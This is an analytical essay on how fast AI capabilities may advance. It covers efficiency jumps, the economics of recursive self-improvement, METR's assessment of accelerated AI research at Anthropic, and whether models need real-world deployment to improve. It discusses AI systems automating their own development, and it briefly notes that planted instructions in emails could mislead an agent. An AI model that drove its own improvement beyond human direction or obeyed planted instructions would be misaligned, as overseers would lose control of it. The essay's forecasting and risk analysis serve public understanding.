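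He also argues that a smooth path would require a bottleneck that lets a promising method produce impressive results but keeps it from superintelligence through hundreds of person-years of work, and he cannot think of one. The work of scaling up is a likely candidate. Suppose a small group matches the best language models with a thousandth of their computation. The group has then found a second way to reach the same level, without a jump in capability. If it increases its computation tenfold every two months, it reaches the computation of those models in six months. Its own staff would see rapid progress, with two intermediate models as warning, while outsiders who saw only the last model would see a jump. How abrupt the change looks therefore depends partly on whether developers skip intermediate model sizes and whether they publish their results.

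### Converting efficiency into years

Effective compute, which is physical computation multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms that use it, gives a rough measure of a jump's size. Sarma and colleagues estimate that training computation has grown four- to sixfold a year since 2010. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) found in *Algorithmic progress in language models* that the computation needed for a given performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, a gain of 2.8 times a year. If we round these rates to fivefold for physical computation and threefold for algorithms, effective compute grows 15-fold a year.

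If effective compute normally grows by a factor of *g* each year, a sudden *k*-fold efficiency gain equals ln *k* / ln *g* years of normal growth. For a 10-fold gain and *g* = 15, this is 2.30 / 2.71, or 0.85 years. A 1,000-fold gain equals about 2.6 years, only three times as much, because the number of years grows with the logarithm of the gain.

The table keeps hardware growth at fivefold and varies the pace of algorithmic progress. The second and fourth rows use halving times of 14 and 5 months, the ends of Ho and colleagues' 95% interval.

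| Yearly gain from algorithms | Growth of effective compute | 10-fold jump | 1,000-fold jump | Million-fold jump |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 times | 6.5 times | 1.2 years | 3.7 years | 7.4 years |
| 1.8 times | 9 times | 1.0 years | 3.1 years | 6.3 years |
| 3 times | 15 times | 0.85 years | 2.6 years | 5.1 years |
| 5.3 times | 26 times | 0.7 years | 2.1 years | 4.2 years |

On the 15-fold assumption, the jump of September 2024 corresponds to an efficiency gain of about five to eight times. Byrnes's guess implies a far larger gain. If training compute has grown five-fold a year since 2022, the largest training runs of 2026 use about 600 times as much as those of 2022. A method that matched today's best models with a thousandth of the 2022 amount would therefore be about 600,000 times as efficient. If the method were used at full scale and the gain held there, it would bring nearly five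 years of progress. At the recent rate of improvement on the Epoch Capabilities Index, that would be more than three times the distance between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5.

The pace of algorithmic progress is the least certain input. The conference version of Ho and colleagues' paper gives a 90% interval of 2 to 22 months for the halving time. Researchers also define algorithmic progress differently. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* counts better training data as well as better algorithms. In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026), Byrnes estimates that the efficiency of the core learning algorithm has improved less than tenfold since 2018, excluding the transformer itself and one correction to how developers sized their models. That is about 30% a year, the rate in the first row of the table.

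Byrnes illustrates the difference with nanochat, a small model that matches OpenAI's GPT-2 from 2019 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tasks. Nanochat costs $73 to train, while GPT-2 cost about $43,000, a 600-fold drop in seven years. He attributes a factor of 6 to cheaper hardware, 5 to the learning algorithm, 2.5 to fitting the software to the machines and 8 to better data. These shares are guesses, but they show how training costs can fall a lot with only a modest change in the learning method.

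Estimates are much higher when they measure how quickly models trained with less computation catch up with earlier leaders. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, finds 16- to 60-fold gains a year between 2023 and 2025. A commenter on LessWrong objected that the result depends heavily on two models, Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3. Their developers are widely thought to have used a lot of computation to make up for inefficient training, so later models could easily look efficient by comparison. The table also concerns advances at the frontier, which are a different task from catching up.

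### Gains that appear only at large scale

A fixed multiplier is a simplification. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to identify the inventions behind the 22,000-fold gain that Ho and colleagues estimated for 2012 to 2023. They removed improvements from a small transformer, singly and together, and measured how much more computation it needed to reach the same performance. Most improvements reduced the computation needed by less than a factor of two. Their effects also overlapped, so multiplying the separate gains overstated the total. By that method, a modern transformer would be 21.7 times as efficient as an LSTM, an older type of network, but the measured figure was 7.9.

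Gundlach and colleagues found the missing gains when they made the models larger. The transformer was about 8 times as efficient as the LSTM at a modest level of performance and 29 times as efficient at a higher level. Extrapolating to the amount of computation that developers used in 2017 gives a factor of about 77. For the period to 2023, the researchers can account for a 3,360-fold gain. Replacing LSTMs with early transformers contributes a factor of 352, the correction in model sizing contributes 3.7, and everything else contributes about 2.6.

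So the history of efficiency looks much less even than a steady halving every eight months. One invention produced most of the gains, which favours those who expect jumps. But at the scale of its own time, even that invention was worth about 1.6 years of progress at today's rate, and the rest of its advantage emerged gradually as developers bought more chips. The evidence also relies on a long extrapolation, since the largest transformer in these experiments had 29 million parameters and DeepSeek-V3 uses 37 billion for each token.

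If a method's advantage grows with scale, discovering it later brings a larger jump. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* points out that a method worth a factor of 3 today might be worth 100 if someone found it later, when training runs are larger. But larger runs also make such a method easier to notice. Forethought gives the example of a world that had never discovered the transformer, where by 2026 even a badly built one would beat an LSTM a hundredfold. An undiscovered method with a very large advantage at today's scale would therefore have to be one that crude attempts do not reveal.

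Narayanan and Kapoor expect methods to turn over slowly because researchers herd around popular ideas. If new ideas struggle in crowded fields, as Chu and Evans found, the next important method could arrive late but still bring a large jump. A neglected idea doesn't get the years of minor improvements that would have spread out its effect, and when researchers eventually take it up, they can run it on much larger computers. Neural networks, which Narayanan and Kapoor cite as an example of neglect, performed poorly for decades and then displaced rival methods within a few years. Herding also ends quickly once a result is convincing. For example, several competing companies released reasoning models within months of o1.

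The need for a new method also wouldn't necessarily delay advanced AI by much. Companies concentrate on making language models larger and better because that still works. If it stopped working, they could use their thousands of researchers and large supply of chips to look for an alternative. No one knows how long this search would take. Byrnes thinks language models will never reach human-level AI, but he still expects it in 5 to 25 years. Yann LeCun, another critic of language models, said in 2024 that it would take "several years if not a decade" and could take much longer, according to Sarma and colleagues.

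### Abilities that more computation would not have bought

The conversion into years assumes that the old method would eventually have reached the same level. It doesn't work if no amount of computation would have been enough. Suppose that language models, however large, level off at 20% success on jobs that require six months of learning on site. If a continual learner succeeds 60% of the time, its lead on those jobs can't be expressed in years, because language models would never reach 60%. The same system might be only slightly ahead, or even behind, on a general index of short tasks. The nuclear weapon in AI Impacts' survey was a break of this sort, and the efficiency figures can't rule out another.

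Such a jump would also affect more than the first of Narayanan and Kapoor's four stages. Their view assumes that people must do a good deal of development work to fit AI to each use. Byrnes replies that eight billion people share roughly the same brain design, and any of them can take up industrial design without a research project to adapt their brain to it. An AI that learned as generally could do the same, so closing the gap in capability would also remove much of the work of turning a model into a product.

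Adoption would still take time, because a system that learns on the job needs time in the job, and someone has to give it access and correct its mistakes. Such a system would also be harder to supply. A provider can now serve all its customers with one set of parameters and test that set before release. A model that keeps learning becomes a different model in each workplace, and the provider would have to store every version and keep checking it.

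## Whether AI research can speed itself up

AI companies increasingly use their own models to look for better training methods, which could start recursive self-improvement. Some people apply that term to any technology that helps its own development, which would cover most tools in history. Others, including the AI company Anthropic, reserve it for a system that could design and build its successor without people.

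*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) defines a more precise condition, self-sustaining acceleration, in which progress keeps getting faster even when a company hires nobody and buys no more chips. Fully automating AI research would not guarantee this, because the difficulty of finding improvements could grow faster than the automated researchers' abilities. The acceleration could also begin while people still do part of the work.

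### Why slow adoption elsewhere does not slow the loop

AI laboratories face few of the barriers that slow AI adoption in hospitals and ministries. Their staff know the models' weaknesses, and a model's bad suggestion usually leads only to a failed experiment, not to a harmed patient. Automatic tests catch many coding errors, and no regulator has to approve each use. The AI Futures Project therefore thinks that Narayanan and Kapoor's points about slow diffusion "lose most of their force" inside the laboratories.

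The laboratories' figures support this. Anthropic reports in *When AI builds itself* that its model Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026, up from a few per cent before February 2025. Anthropic changed how it produces most of its software in about 15 months, whereas factories needed decades to reorganise around electric motors. Cunningham and colleagues cite a July 2026 statement by OpenAI that the share of its research computation going to internal coding models grew 100-fold in six months.

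Laboratories do have frictions of their own. Anthropic's engineers now write code faster than their colleagues can review it, and its staff have more ideas than they can pursue. Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* predicts that people will keep arguing about which projects get the chips, a process it describes as much harder to automate than coding.

Slow adoption by customers could still hold back the loop by reducing the money available for research. But outside investors fund much of the laboratories' spending, so a law firm that waits five years to buy AI software does little to delay the next model.

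### When better software speeds up research

Economists often analyse the loop with a model of invention that Charles Jones published in 1995. Let *A* be the efficiency of AI software, which doubles when developers need half as much computation to reach the same capability. Let *R* be research effort. The growth rate of *A* is

*c* · *A*^(−β) · *R*^λ

where *c* is a constant. The exponent β measures how much harder it becomes to find improvements as the easy ones run out. If β is 0.5, each doubling of *A* cuts the growth rate by 29% unless effort increases. The exponent λ measures how much extra effort helps. It is normally below 1, because researchers duplicate each other's work and some steps have to wait for others. If λ is 0.6, doubling the effort raises the growth rate by 52%. With these values, human researchers could keep *A* growing at a steady rate only by increasing their effort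 by 78% for every doubling.

Now suppose that AI does all the research and that effort grows in proportion to *A*, for example because doubling software efficiency lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers. The growth rate becomes *c* · *A*^(λ − β), so progress accelerates only if λ exceeds β. With λ = 0.6 and β = 0.5, each doubling of *A* takes about 7% less time than the one before. If the first takes a year, ten doublings take seven and a half years instead of ten, and the eleventh takes six months. In theory, *A* becomes infinite after 15 years, but the acceleration is mild for a long time.

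Research also needs experiments, which require chips. Suppose effort depends equally on AI researchers and computation for experiments, with *R* proportional to the square root of each. If the computation stays fixed, doubling *A* multiplies *R*^λ by only 2^0.3. The condition for acceleration becomes 0.3 > 0.5, which is false, so each doubling takes about 15% longer than the last. Ten doublings take about 20 years, and the eleventh takes four years. The same λ and β can therefore give either result, depending on how well clever researchers can make up for a shortage of experiments.

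That last quantity is poorly known. Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu, two of Cunningham's co-authors, tried to estimate it in 2025 from changes in the relative prices of labour and computation, but their results were inconclusive, so the 50–50 split above is only an illustration. Fixed computation would matter less if AI researchers could learn as much from much smaller experiments, and more if they had to test every new idea at full scale.

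### How far the loop is from sustaining itself

Researchers can estimate the ratio of λ to β without knowing either exponent. When *A* and *R* both grow at steady rates, the ratio equals the growth rate of *A* divided by that of *R*. Cunningham and colleagues assume that both triple every year, based on Ho and colleagues' estimate of algorithmic progress for *A* and the growth of laboratories' staff and chips for *R*. The ratio is then 1, which is the boundary in the simple model where AI does all the research and effort keeps pace with *A*.

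In practice AI does only part of the research, so they add two more factors: how much research effort increases as models become more capable, and how much capability increases as software becomes more efficient. Progress sustains its own acceleration if the product of all three factors exceeds 1. They estimate the last factor at about 6.5 from Epoch AI's data, so a tenfold increase in effective compute adds about 15 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). If algorithms improve threefold a year and training compute grows four- to fivefold, the ECI should rise by 16 to 18 points a year, which is roughly consistent with the 14 that Epoch measured recently.

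With these values, the feedback can sustain itself only if each additional ECI point raises research effort by at least 15%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7, so switching to it would have to make Anthropic's research at least 15% more productive. The actual gain has probably been smaller. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when studies had not clearly found that AI made engineers more productive. In 2026, Anthropic's staff estimated that AI made them about four times as productive. Spread over 16 points, that is about 9% per point, so Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the feedback is not yet strong enough.

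The 9% is probably too high. It relies on people's own estimates, and it treats a gain in staff productivity as an equal gain in research, although much research also depends on computation. If staff made up half of research effort, as in the earlier example, a fourfold gain in their productivity would only double the total, which works out to about 4% per point. The staff were also rating Claude Mythos Preview, while the calculation uses a different model's score.

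The 15% threshold is uncertain too, because estimates of algorithmic progress vary widely. The following table still assumes that research effort triples each year, and uses four of the estimates that Cunningham and colleagues list. The lowest comes from Gundlach and colleagues' work on large-scale pretraining, and the highest is Epoch AI's 2026 estimate for all stages of training.

| Yearly gain in efficiency | Ratio of λ to β | Extra research effort needed per ECI point |
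|---|---|---|
| 2.5 times | 0.8 | 18% |
| 3 times | 1.0 | 15% |
| 3.5 times | 1.1 | 13% |
| 10 times | 2.1 | 7% |

The 9% in the bottom row would already be enough. But that row is hard to reconcile with the rest of the model, because tenfold progress in algorithms and the usual growth in computation should have raised the ECI by about 25 points a year. A gap is therefore a reasonable finding, but its size could easily be wrong by a factor of two or more. Cunningham and colleagues also expect the gain per point to grow, since the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers much more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2.

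In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, the futurist Ramez Naam estimates a much wider gap, with the loop needing to be five to ten times as strong as it is to sustain itself. In Cunningham and colleagues' calculation, a gap of that size would mean that AI had multiplied total research productivity by only 1.3 to 1.6 over the 16 points, instead of by four. Much of the disagreement could therefore be about how much AI helps researchers. Naam adds that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI progress and that he may be doing the same.

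A feedback loop that is too weak to sustain itself can still make progress much faster. Suppose each gain in efficiency lets AI produce a further gain half as large, which produces another half the size of that one, and so on. The total is 1 + ½ + ¼ + …, or twice the original gain. As long as companies keep adding people and chips at the usual rate, algorithmic progress would eventually run at double speed and stay there.

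### Why narrow abilities are likely to accelerate first

The loop only requires AI to get better at AI research, which could happen without much improvement at nursing or running a company. Cunningham and colleagues therefore separate a narrow capability, which helps find better algorithms, from a broad capability, which produces economic value but doesn't feed back into research. Whether the broad capability also accelerates depends on how much it benefits from better algorithms. If it needs data that only hospitals or factories can supply, each further improvement in algorithms could help it less.

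They think a narrow acceleration is the more likely of the two in the near term. AI improves fastest on tasks where software can easily check the result, and many of these tasks, like making code run faster, are also among the easiest ways for AI to help AI research. So a company might produce remarkable proofs and much cheaper models while its systems remained mediocre at messy work. A narrow system might also discover a way for models to learn efficiently on the job, which would quickly spread the gains to other work.

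Even the narrow acceleration could stall. Suppose training a model involves two processes that each account for half the cost, and AI can improve only one of them. If AI makes that process almost free, the cost of training nearly halves, then stops falling until someone improves the other process. Some improvements also have a limit. A program that already uses half of a chip's capacity can at most double its speed. Cunningham and colleagues call the result a "growth spurt", in which progress accelerates for a while and then slows.

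A test by METR fits this pattern. METR asked AI agents, models that carry out long tasks with software tools, to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model. The agents found the first improvements cheaply, but their progress nearly stopped after a few thousand dollars per run. Human contributors kept finding improvements, at a labour cost of about $2,500 for each 1% gain in speed. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* notes that the result concerns what agents can do alone and gives little information about how much they help human researchers.

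Experiments at Anthropic and elsewhere point to a similar division. Anthropic regularly asks its models to speed up a program that trains a small AI model. Claude Opus 4 made it about three times as fast in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it four times as fast. In another experiment, Claude agents worked on whether a weak AI model can supervise a stronger one. They closed 97% of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and what the strong model achieves when trained on correct answers, while two human researchers closed 23% in about a week. But people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the agents' method did not transfer cleanly to Anthropic's full-scale models.

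Agents did much worse without a score to measure their progress. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) tested agents on the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The agents had six days and thousands of dollars of computation. They completed all the engineering without help but made no substantial progress on the questions. The papers' original authors graded the results and rejected both. The test covered only two cases, but it is closer to ordinary research than a contest to make a given program faster.

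Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of language models, argues in *No need to panic about Anthropic’s new blog* that Anthropic has demonstrated faster coding under human control, and that artificial general intelligence will need new ideas. Anthropic's answer to this kind of objection is that ideas on the scale of the transformer arrive years apart, and that most progress in between comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it. Both can be right, because automated engineering could greatly speed up progress with current methods without producing an ability such as continual learning. It would still help researchers looking for such an ability by letting them test ideas faster.

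### From lines of code to research

The laboratories' most striking figures measure activity, so it is hard to tell from them how much faster research is moving. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024, but Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. If coding takes half of a researcher's time and becomes eight times as fast, the researcher finishes the whole job only about 1.8 times as fast, because the other half takes as long as before (Amdahl's law). Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, used standard economic models to conclude that the extra code implies that each researcher's output more than doubled. He assumes that the new code is as good and as concise as the old, and other METR staff disagree with him.

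In September 2026, Anthropic also reported that the share of its research that Claude "leads" had risen from under 1% in February to 26% in August. People still supervised the work, and the figures come from ratings by Anthropic's own models. It separately measured how often Claude suggested a better next step than the one a researcher took. Mythos Preview did so 64% of the time, but Anthropic had deliberately picked moments when the researcher was about to take a detour. In a second set of cases, where the researcher had chosen well, Anthropic's models had the better suggestion only about 20% of the time.

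Surveys have the same weakness as Anthropic's estimates of its own staff's productivity. In one by METR (2026), technical workers estimated that AI had made their work 1.3 times as valuable by March 2025 and twice as valuable by March 2026. METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of any group, perhaps because they knew how often such estimates are wrong. METR (2026) had found that experienced open-source developers in early 2025 took 19% longer on tasks when they used AI. In a later study, developers from the original group took an estimated 18% less time with AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. The real gain may be larger, because the experiment lost some of the developers and tasks that might benefit most from AI.

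### The doubling at Anthropic

Until the autumn of 2026, outsiders had to work out the pace of research mostly from such indirect figures. In September, Anthropic had not yet found a sustained doubling of its pace. On 5 November, METR published a newer estimate in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR had spent 11 weeks examining internal data, including scores for unreleased models, and interviewing about 15 staff. It concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or three times.

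The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the ECI. Since October 2025, the company's scores have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Zvi points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the released models alone could also fit a single jump at Mythos and an otherwise unchanged rate. The unreleased models make that reading difficult. They also explain why Anthropic's estimates of the speed-up rose through the autumn, from at least 1.5 times in its September document on Opus 5.5 to 1.7 times in a later one on Haiku 5.5.

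METR attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI's help with research, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), but it calls this share very uncertain and thinks other causes played a large role in late 2025. It is confident that faster growth in training computation did not cause the acceleration. So far, AI has mostly helped by assisting people and has made few fully autonomous contributions.

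A doubling is a large effect for research assistance. Hyperdimensional starts from an estimate by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that a laboratory's algorithms become about four times as efficient each year. It suggests that automation might raise that to 4.8 or 8 times, and calls 40 times possible but unlikely. If computation grows fivefold a year, as assumed in the earlier conversion into years, these gains would speed up the growth of effective compute by 6%, 23% and 77% respectively. Even the largest speedup, a factor of 1.77, is below 1.9. Either Anthropic's research has become several times as productive, or the same gain in efficiency now raises its benchmark scores more than it used to. METR allows for the second possibility, because the index covers tasks that are easy to check. It also notes that progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would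 make the recent pace look exceptional.

Outsiders cannot settle this question, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, said in a statement in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) that publishing the causes of the speed-up could help others go faster. He accepted that removing the evidence makes METR's work harder to check, and said many of METR's conclusions matched his own.

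The doubling does not contradict Cunningham and colleagues, since a loop with half the critical strength could produce it. It is harder to say whether the loop has become stronger since their calculation. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that staff using the best internal model rated themselves 12 times as productive as without AI, twice the figure they gave for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. At 15% per ECI point, a doubling of productivity would meet the threshold if the newer model were less than five points ahead of Mythos 5. But the ratings come from informal polls on the company's chat system, and METR treats them as very weak evidence. A person who works faster also does not speed up the whole company to the same degree.

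In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR saw no major bottleneck that would stop further progress in the next 12 months. However, it changed its mind about the bottlenecks several times during the investigation and is not confident in this finding. METR also thought it plausible that Anthropic's mid-July models had crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research, though it agreed that the risk of catastrophe from them was low.

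So far AI has taken over more of the work month by month while people still direct the research. Narayanan and Kapoor predicted this gradual increase in automation, and the AI Futures Project also expected it. But Anthropic's recent progress supports the AI Futures Project's reply that gradual growth can be very steep. At twice Epoch's rate of 14 points a year, models would improve by as much as the gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 in less than nine months, even if AI never does research without people.

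## Whether better models need real-world use first

Most of the work that has sped up at Anthropic is work a company can do and check on its own computers. Narayanan and Kapoor's strongest answer to the objection is that laboratories can't develop many other abilities this way. In their view, a model becomes good at running a warehouse or handling a legal dispute only after people have used earlier versions for such work and found where those versions fail. If they are right, slow adoption also slows the growth of capability, and laboratories can't develop models far more capable than the ones their customers already use.

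### The loop between use and improvement

Narayanan and Kapoor describe a feedback loop between innovation and diffusion. A company releases a product that is good enough for limited use. People try it in situations its developers did not foresee, and some of the results are bad. The developers use these failures to train or redesign the next version. Because that version is better, people trust it with more, which produces new failures to learn from. Narayanan adds in his slide talk that the loop matters more now because models have learned what they could from the internet and have to learn by doing.

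The Knight First Amendment Institute essay compares two cases to show how much the speed of this loop can vary. AlphaZero, a program that taught itself board games, needed only hours, and Newman's article in Second Thoughts says it took three to play chess better than any human in history. AlphaZero could play as many games against itself as its computers allowed, the rules gave an exact result for each, and losing a game did no harm. Self-driving cars improved through a similar loop, in which better software let the cars drive in more realistic conditions and so collect better data. But this took more than two decades, because a developer cannot safely put a thousand times as many cars on the road until the current version has proved reliable.

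Physical danger is one of several reasons the loop can be slow. Much of an organisation's knowledge is tacit, or unwritten, so a model cannot learn it by reading. Narayanan and Kapoor expect that each sector will need its own loop, and that for complex tasks each organisation may need one. Privacy rules and trade secrets also make it hard for organisations to pool what they learn. To go beyond existing human knowledge, AI may need experiments on people or institutions, such as drug trials or changes in economic policy. Narayanan and Kapoor think societies should not let developers scale up these experiments quickly.

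Narayanan said in a conversation with Cotra that models can learn to handle unusual cases, but will often have to do so by performing real tasks inside real organisations. He was correcting her summary of the argument, in which programmers would always have to write special rules for such cases.

### Self-driving cars in 2026

In 2025, Newman wrote that Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving company, was still not available on freeways or in snow. The service has grown quickly since then. Waymo opened in Austin in March 2025 and in at least ten more American cities by early September 2026, for a total of 14, according to dpa-AFX's *Waymo Expands Robotaxi Service To Denver, San Diego And Tampa* (2026). Its fleet had passed 4,000 vehicles. In California alone, Waymo completed 1,528,823 driverless rides in September, or about 51,000 a day, according to Hubbard's *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record,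 But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (2026). Its cars drive nearly half their miles there without a passenger, which is bad for business but still adds driving experience.

Self-driving software took most of two decades to become good enough for a few cities, but Waymo then entered ten more in 18 months. It did not have to repeat the whole process in each city, because most of what the software had learned in Phoenix or San Francisco also applied in Nashville. The example is therefore less reassuring than it was in 2025, since slow learning in the first cities does not guarantee slow spread afterwards. Still, the spread is slow by the standards of software. Waymo's first service in Las Vegas covers only parts of the city, and its launches in London and Munich are still only planned.

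The two decades also overstate how long the loop itself took. Google began the project that became Waymo in 2009, before deep learning had become the standard method for recognising objects in images, so some of the delay came from waiting for better methods to be invented. A developer starting today would have them from the beginning and might need far fewer rounds of road testing.

### What a faster learner would still need

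The AI Futures Project argues that the loop is slow only because current AI learns inefficiently. Teenagers learn to drive in a few months of occasional lessons, and some drive reasonably well after 10 to 20 hours. Self-driving software has needed far more experience than that, but no law of nature makes decades of road data necessary. The AI Futures Project sees no reason why future systems could not learn at least as efficiently as people, and it expects learning efficiency to improve along with other AI abilities.

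A teenager who learns to drive in 20 hours, at an average of 30 miles an hour, covers 600 miles. Waymo's cars had driven more than 220 million miles without a driver by March 2026, over 350,000 times as far. But before the first lesson, the teenager has had about 16 years of experience of seeing, moving and guessing what other people will do. Newly qualified drivers also crash much more often than experienced ones, so they meet a lower standard than the public demands of a driverless car. And most of Waymo's miles came after its software could already drive, so they do not show how much practice it needed. The comparison still supports the AI Futures Project's main point, because a system that began with a good general understanding of the physical world would need much less practice on the road.

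How much time this would save depends on where the time goes. One round of the loop takes roughly

*D* / (*k* · *r*) + *T*

days. Here *D* is the number of cases the model needs to learn from, *k* is the number of copies in use, *r* is the number of cases each copy handles in a day, and *T* is the wait until the results are known. Suppose a model for customer service needs a million calls, and 1,000 copies take 50 calls a day each. If customers complain at once when something goes wrong, the round takes 20 days. A model that learns ten times as efficiently needs 100,000 calls, so the round takes two days.

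Efficient learning saves much less time when results arrive late. If a drug's effect takes two years to appear, a round of testing takes more than two years whether the model needs 1,000 patients or 100. Efficient learning could still help a lot by reducing the number of rounds, but only a reliable simulation or an early sign of the result could shorten the wait in each one. Narayanan agreed in the conversation with Cotra that truly convincing simulations would count against his view.

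Even after a system has finished learning, its developer needs another kind of data to show that it is safe. An examiner can license a teenager after a short test because there is long experience of how people who pass it go on to drive, but there is no such record for a new kind of driver. American drivers have roughly one fatal crash per 100 million miles. If a self-driving car were as dangerous as they are, the chance that it would drive *n* million miles without a fatal crash would be e^(−*n*/100). This chance falls below 5% at about 300 million miles, so a developer would need that many miles without a fatal crash to show with 95% confidence that its cars were safer than human drivers. If each car drives 200 miles a day, a fleet of 100 would take 41 years, and a fleet of 4,000 would take about one year.

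Evidence about less severe crashes accumulates faster because they are more common. Waymo says its own analysis of those 220 million miles shows that its cars had 94% fewer crashes causing serious injury or death than human drivers over the same distance, according to Asianet Newsable's *Waymo Opens Robotaxi Service in Las Vegas*. For deaths alone, 220 million miles would not be enough to show that the cars are safer, because cars no safer than human drivers would have an 11% chance of causing no fatal crash over that distance.

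Better learning does not reduce the evidence needed to prove that self-driving cars are safe, and a major software change may require collecting some of that evidence again. But the need for proof limits adoption and is little indication of capability, since a car may drive extremely well long before anyone can prove it. The self-driving example mixes the delay in learning to drive with the delay in showing that the cars are safe. Only the first supports the claim that capability has to wait for use. The second disappears wherever a user accepts the risk or does not care about it.

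### How much use is enough

Even where a model does need real experience, it may not need wide adoption. Cotra described how AI companies might hope to avoid needing most of that experience. With illustrative numbers, ten million practice runs on video games might mean that a model needs only 10,000 examples of long, realistic work to become a lawyer, instead of ten million. If each example took a lawyer a week, 10,000 would take about 200 years of work. A company could buy that by hiring 200 lawyers for a year, while nearly every law firm in the country carried on without AI.

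Such a company would still miss some of the real-world experience Narayanan and Kapoor have in mind, because hired experts working on invented cases do not have real clients or a real firm's habits. It could get closer by working with a few willing firms. That would be enough for its models to improve through real use, so slow adoption across a whole profession limits capability much less than the essay implies. The limit is tighter where knowledge differs greatly between organisations, because what a model learns at one hospital may be of little use at the next.

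The AI Futures Project also points out that ChatGPT has a few hundred million conversations a day, and asks how efficiently a model would have to learn to get something useful out of them. These conversations are already a form of deployment, so this is more a claim that one part of the loop is running at enormous scale than an objection to the loop. But the conversations rarely include the outcome, which limits their value as training data. For example, a user who asks how to calm an angry tenant usually doesn't report whether the advice worked.

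Narayanan and Kapoor partly anticipated the argument about efficiency. They doubt that one breakthrough will bring efficient learning in every setting, and note that language models can already learn a limited set of tasks from very few examples in the prompt. That set has probably grown, judging by the steep rise in scores on the ARC-AGI-3 puzzles during 2026. But failing those puzzles does no harm, so they resemble AlphaZero's chess more than driving on a busy road. Narayanan suggested a harder test, in which a model would use only a phrasebook to become as fluent as a person in a language it had never seen. Continual learning would help most here, because a model that kept what it learned could gain from every attempt.

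### Tasks that software can check

Mathematics is the clearest case of rapid progress without deployment. FrontierMath is Epoch AI's set of math problems with answers that software can check, and Tier 4 is its hardest level. When Epoch AI launched Tier 4 in July 2025, the best model solved about 5% of it. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra solved 97.6%.

The two scores come from different versions of the test. The first used 50 problems and the second used a corrected set of 43, after Epoch AI found errors in 42% of the problems across all levels of FrontierMath. The correction explains little of the rise. Even if 42% of the original Tier 4 problems had been impossible to get right, a score of 5% on the whole set would equal only about 9% on the rest. A laboratory can therefore greatly improve a model's performance on research-level mathematics without waiting for mathematicians to change how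 they work. The scores do not measure whether models can choose which problems are worth solving, because Epoch AI chose the problems.

Narayanan and Kapoor expected such differences between tasks. In a newsletter post written a few months after o1 appeared, they noted that reasoning training had brought large gains on exams in mathematics, physics and legal reasoning, smaller gains in biology and econometrics, and almost none in English. They also recalled that reinforcement learning had mastered Atari games about ten years earlier but had not generalised far beyond games, although many researchers had hoped it would lead to general intelligence.

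The same post explains why even a slightly unreliable checker causes trouble. Suppose a model tries a problem until a checker accepts an answer. Each attempt is right with probability *p*, and the checker accepts every right answer but also a fraction *f* of wrong ones. The accepted answer is then right with probability

*p* / (*p* + (1 − *p*) · *f*)

If *f*, the share of wrong answers the checker accepts, is 5% and the model is right half the time, 95% of accepted answers are right. If the model is right only 1% of the time, that figure drops to 17%, and more attempts cannot raise it. Narayanan and Kapoor found that in realistic coding tasks, performance stopped improving after about ten attempts and then began to fall. A checker that is good enough for easy problems can therefore be useless for hard ones, where a model most needs to improve. Outside mathematics and programming, the check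 is often a person's opinion or a result that arrives months later.

Work on a computer lies in between. In the OSWorld benchmarks, models operate ordinary programs on a virtual computer, and the tasks in OSWorld 2.0 are long. On long tasks, the scoring rule can matter as much as the model. If a task has 20 steps and a model gets each one right 95% of the time, it completes only 36% of tasks without a mistake, but it scores 95% under a rule that gives credit for each step. Scores calculated under different rules therefore don't belong on the same trend line.

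A high score on whole tasks would show that developers can teach a model to use office software without waiting for offices to adopt it. They can reset a virtual computer after every mistake and let the model try again, thousands of times if necessary. In a real account, an email sent to the wrong client cannot be undone, and the model may read messages containing instructions planted to mislead it. So even a perfect score would not show how the model performs when mistakes have serious consequences.

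Physical work is even harder to practise this way. In a randomised trial with 153 novices, one group could use AI models from mid-2025 for biology laboratory work, and the other could use only the internet. Four people (5.2%) in the AI group completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with five (6.6%) in the other group. With so few successes, the rough 95% interval ranges from AI cutting the chance of success by nearly four fifths to almost tripling it.

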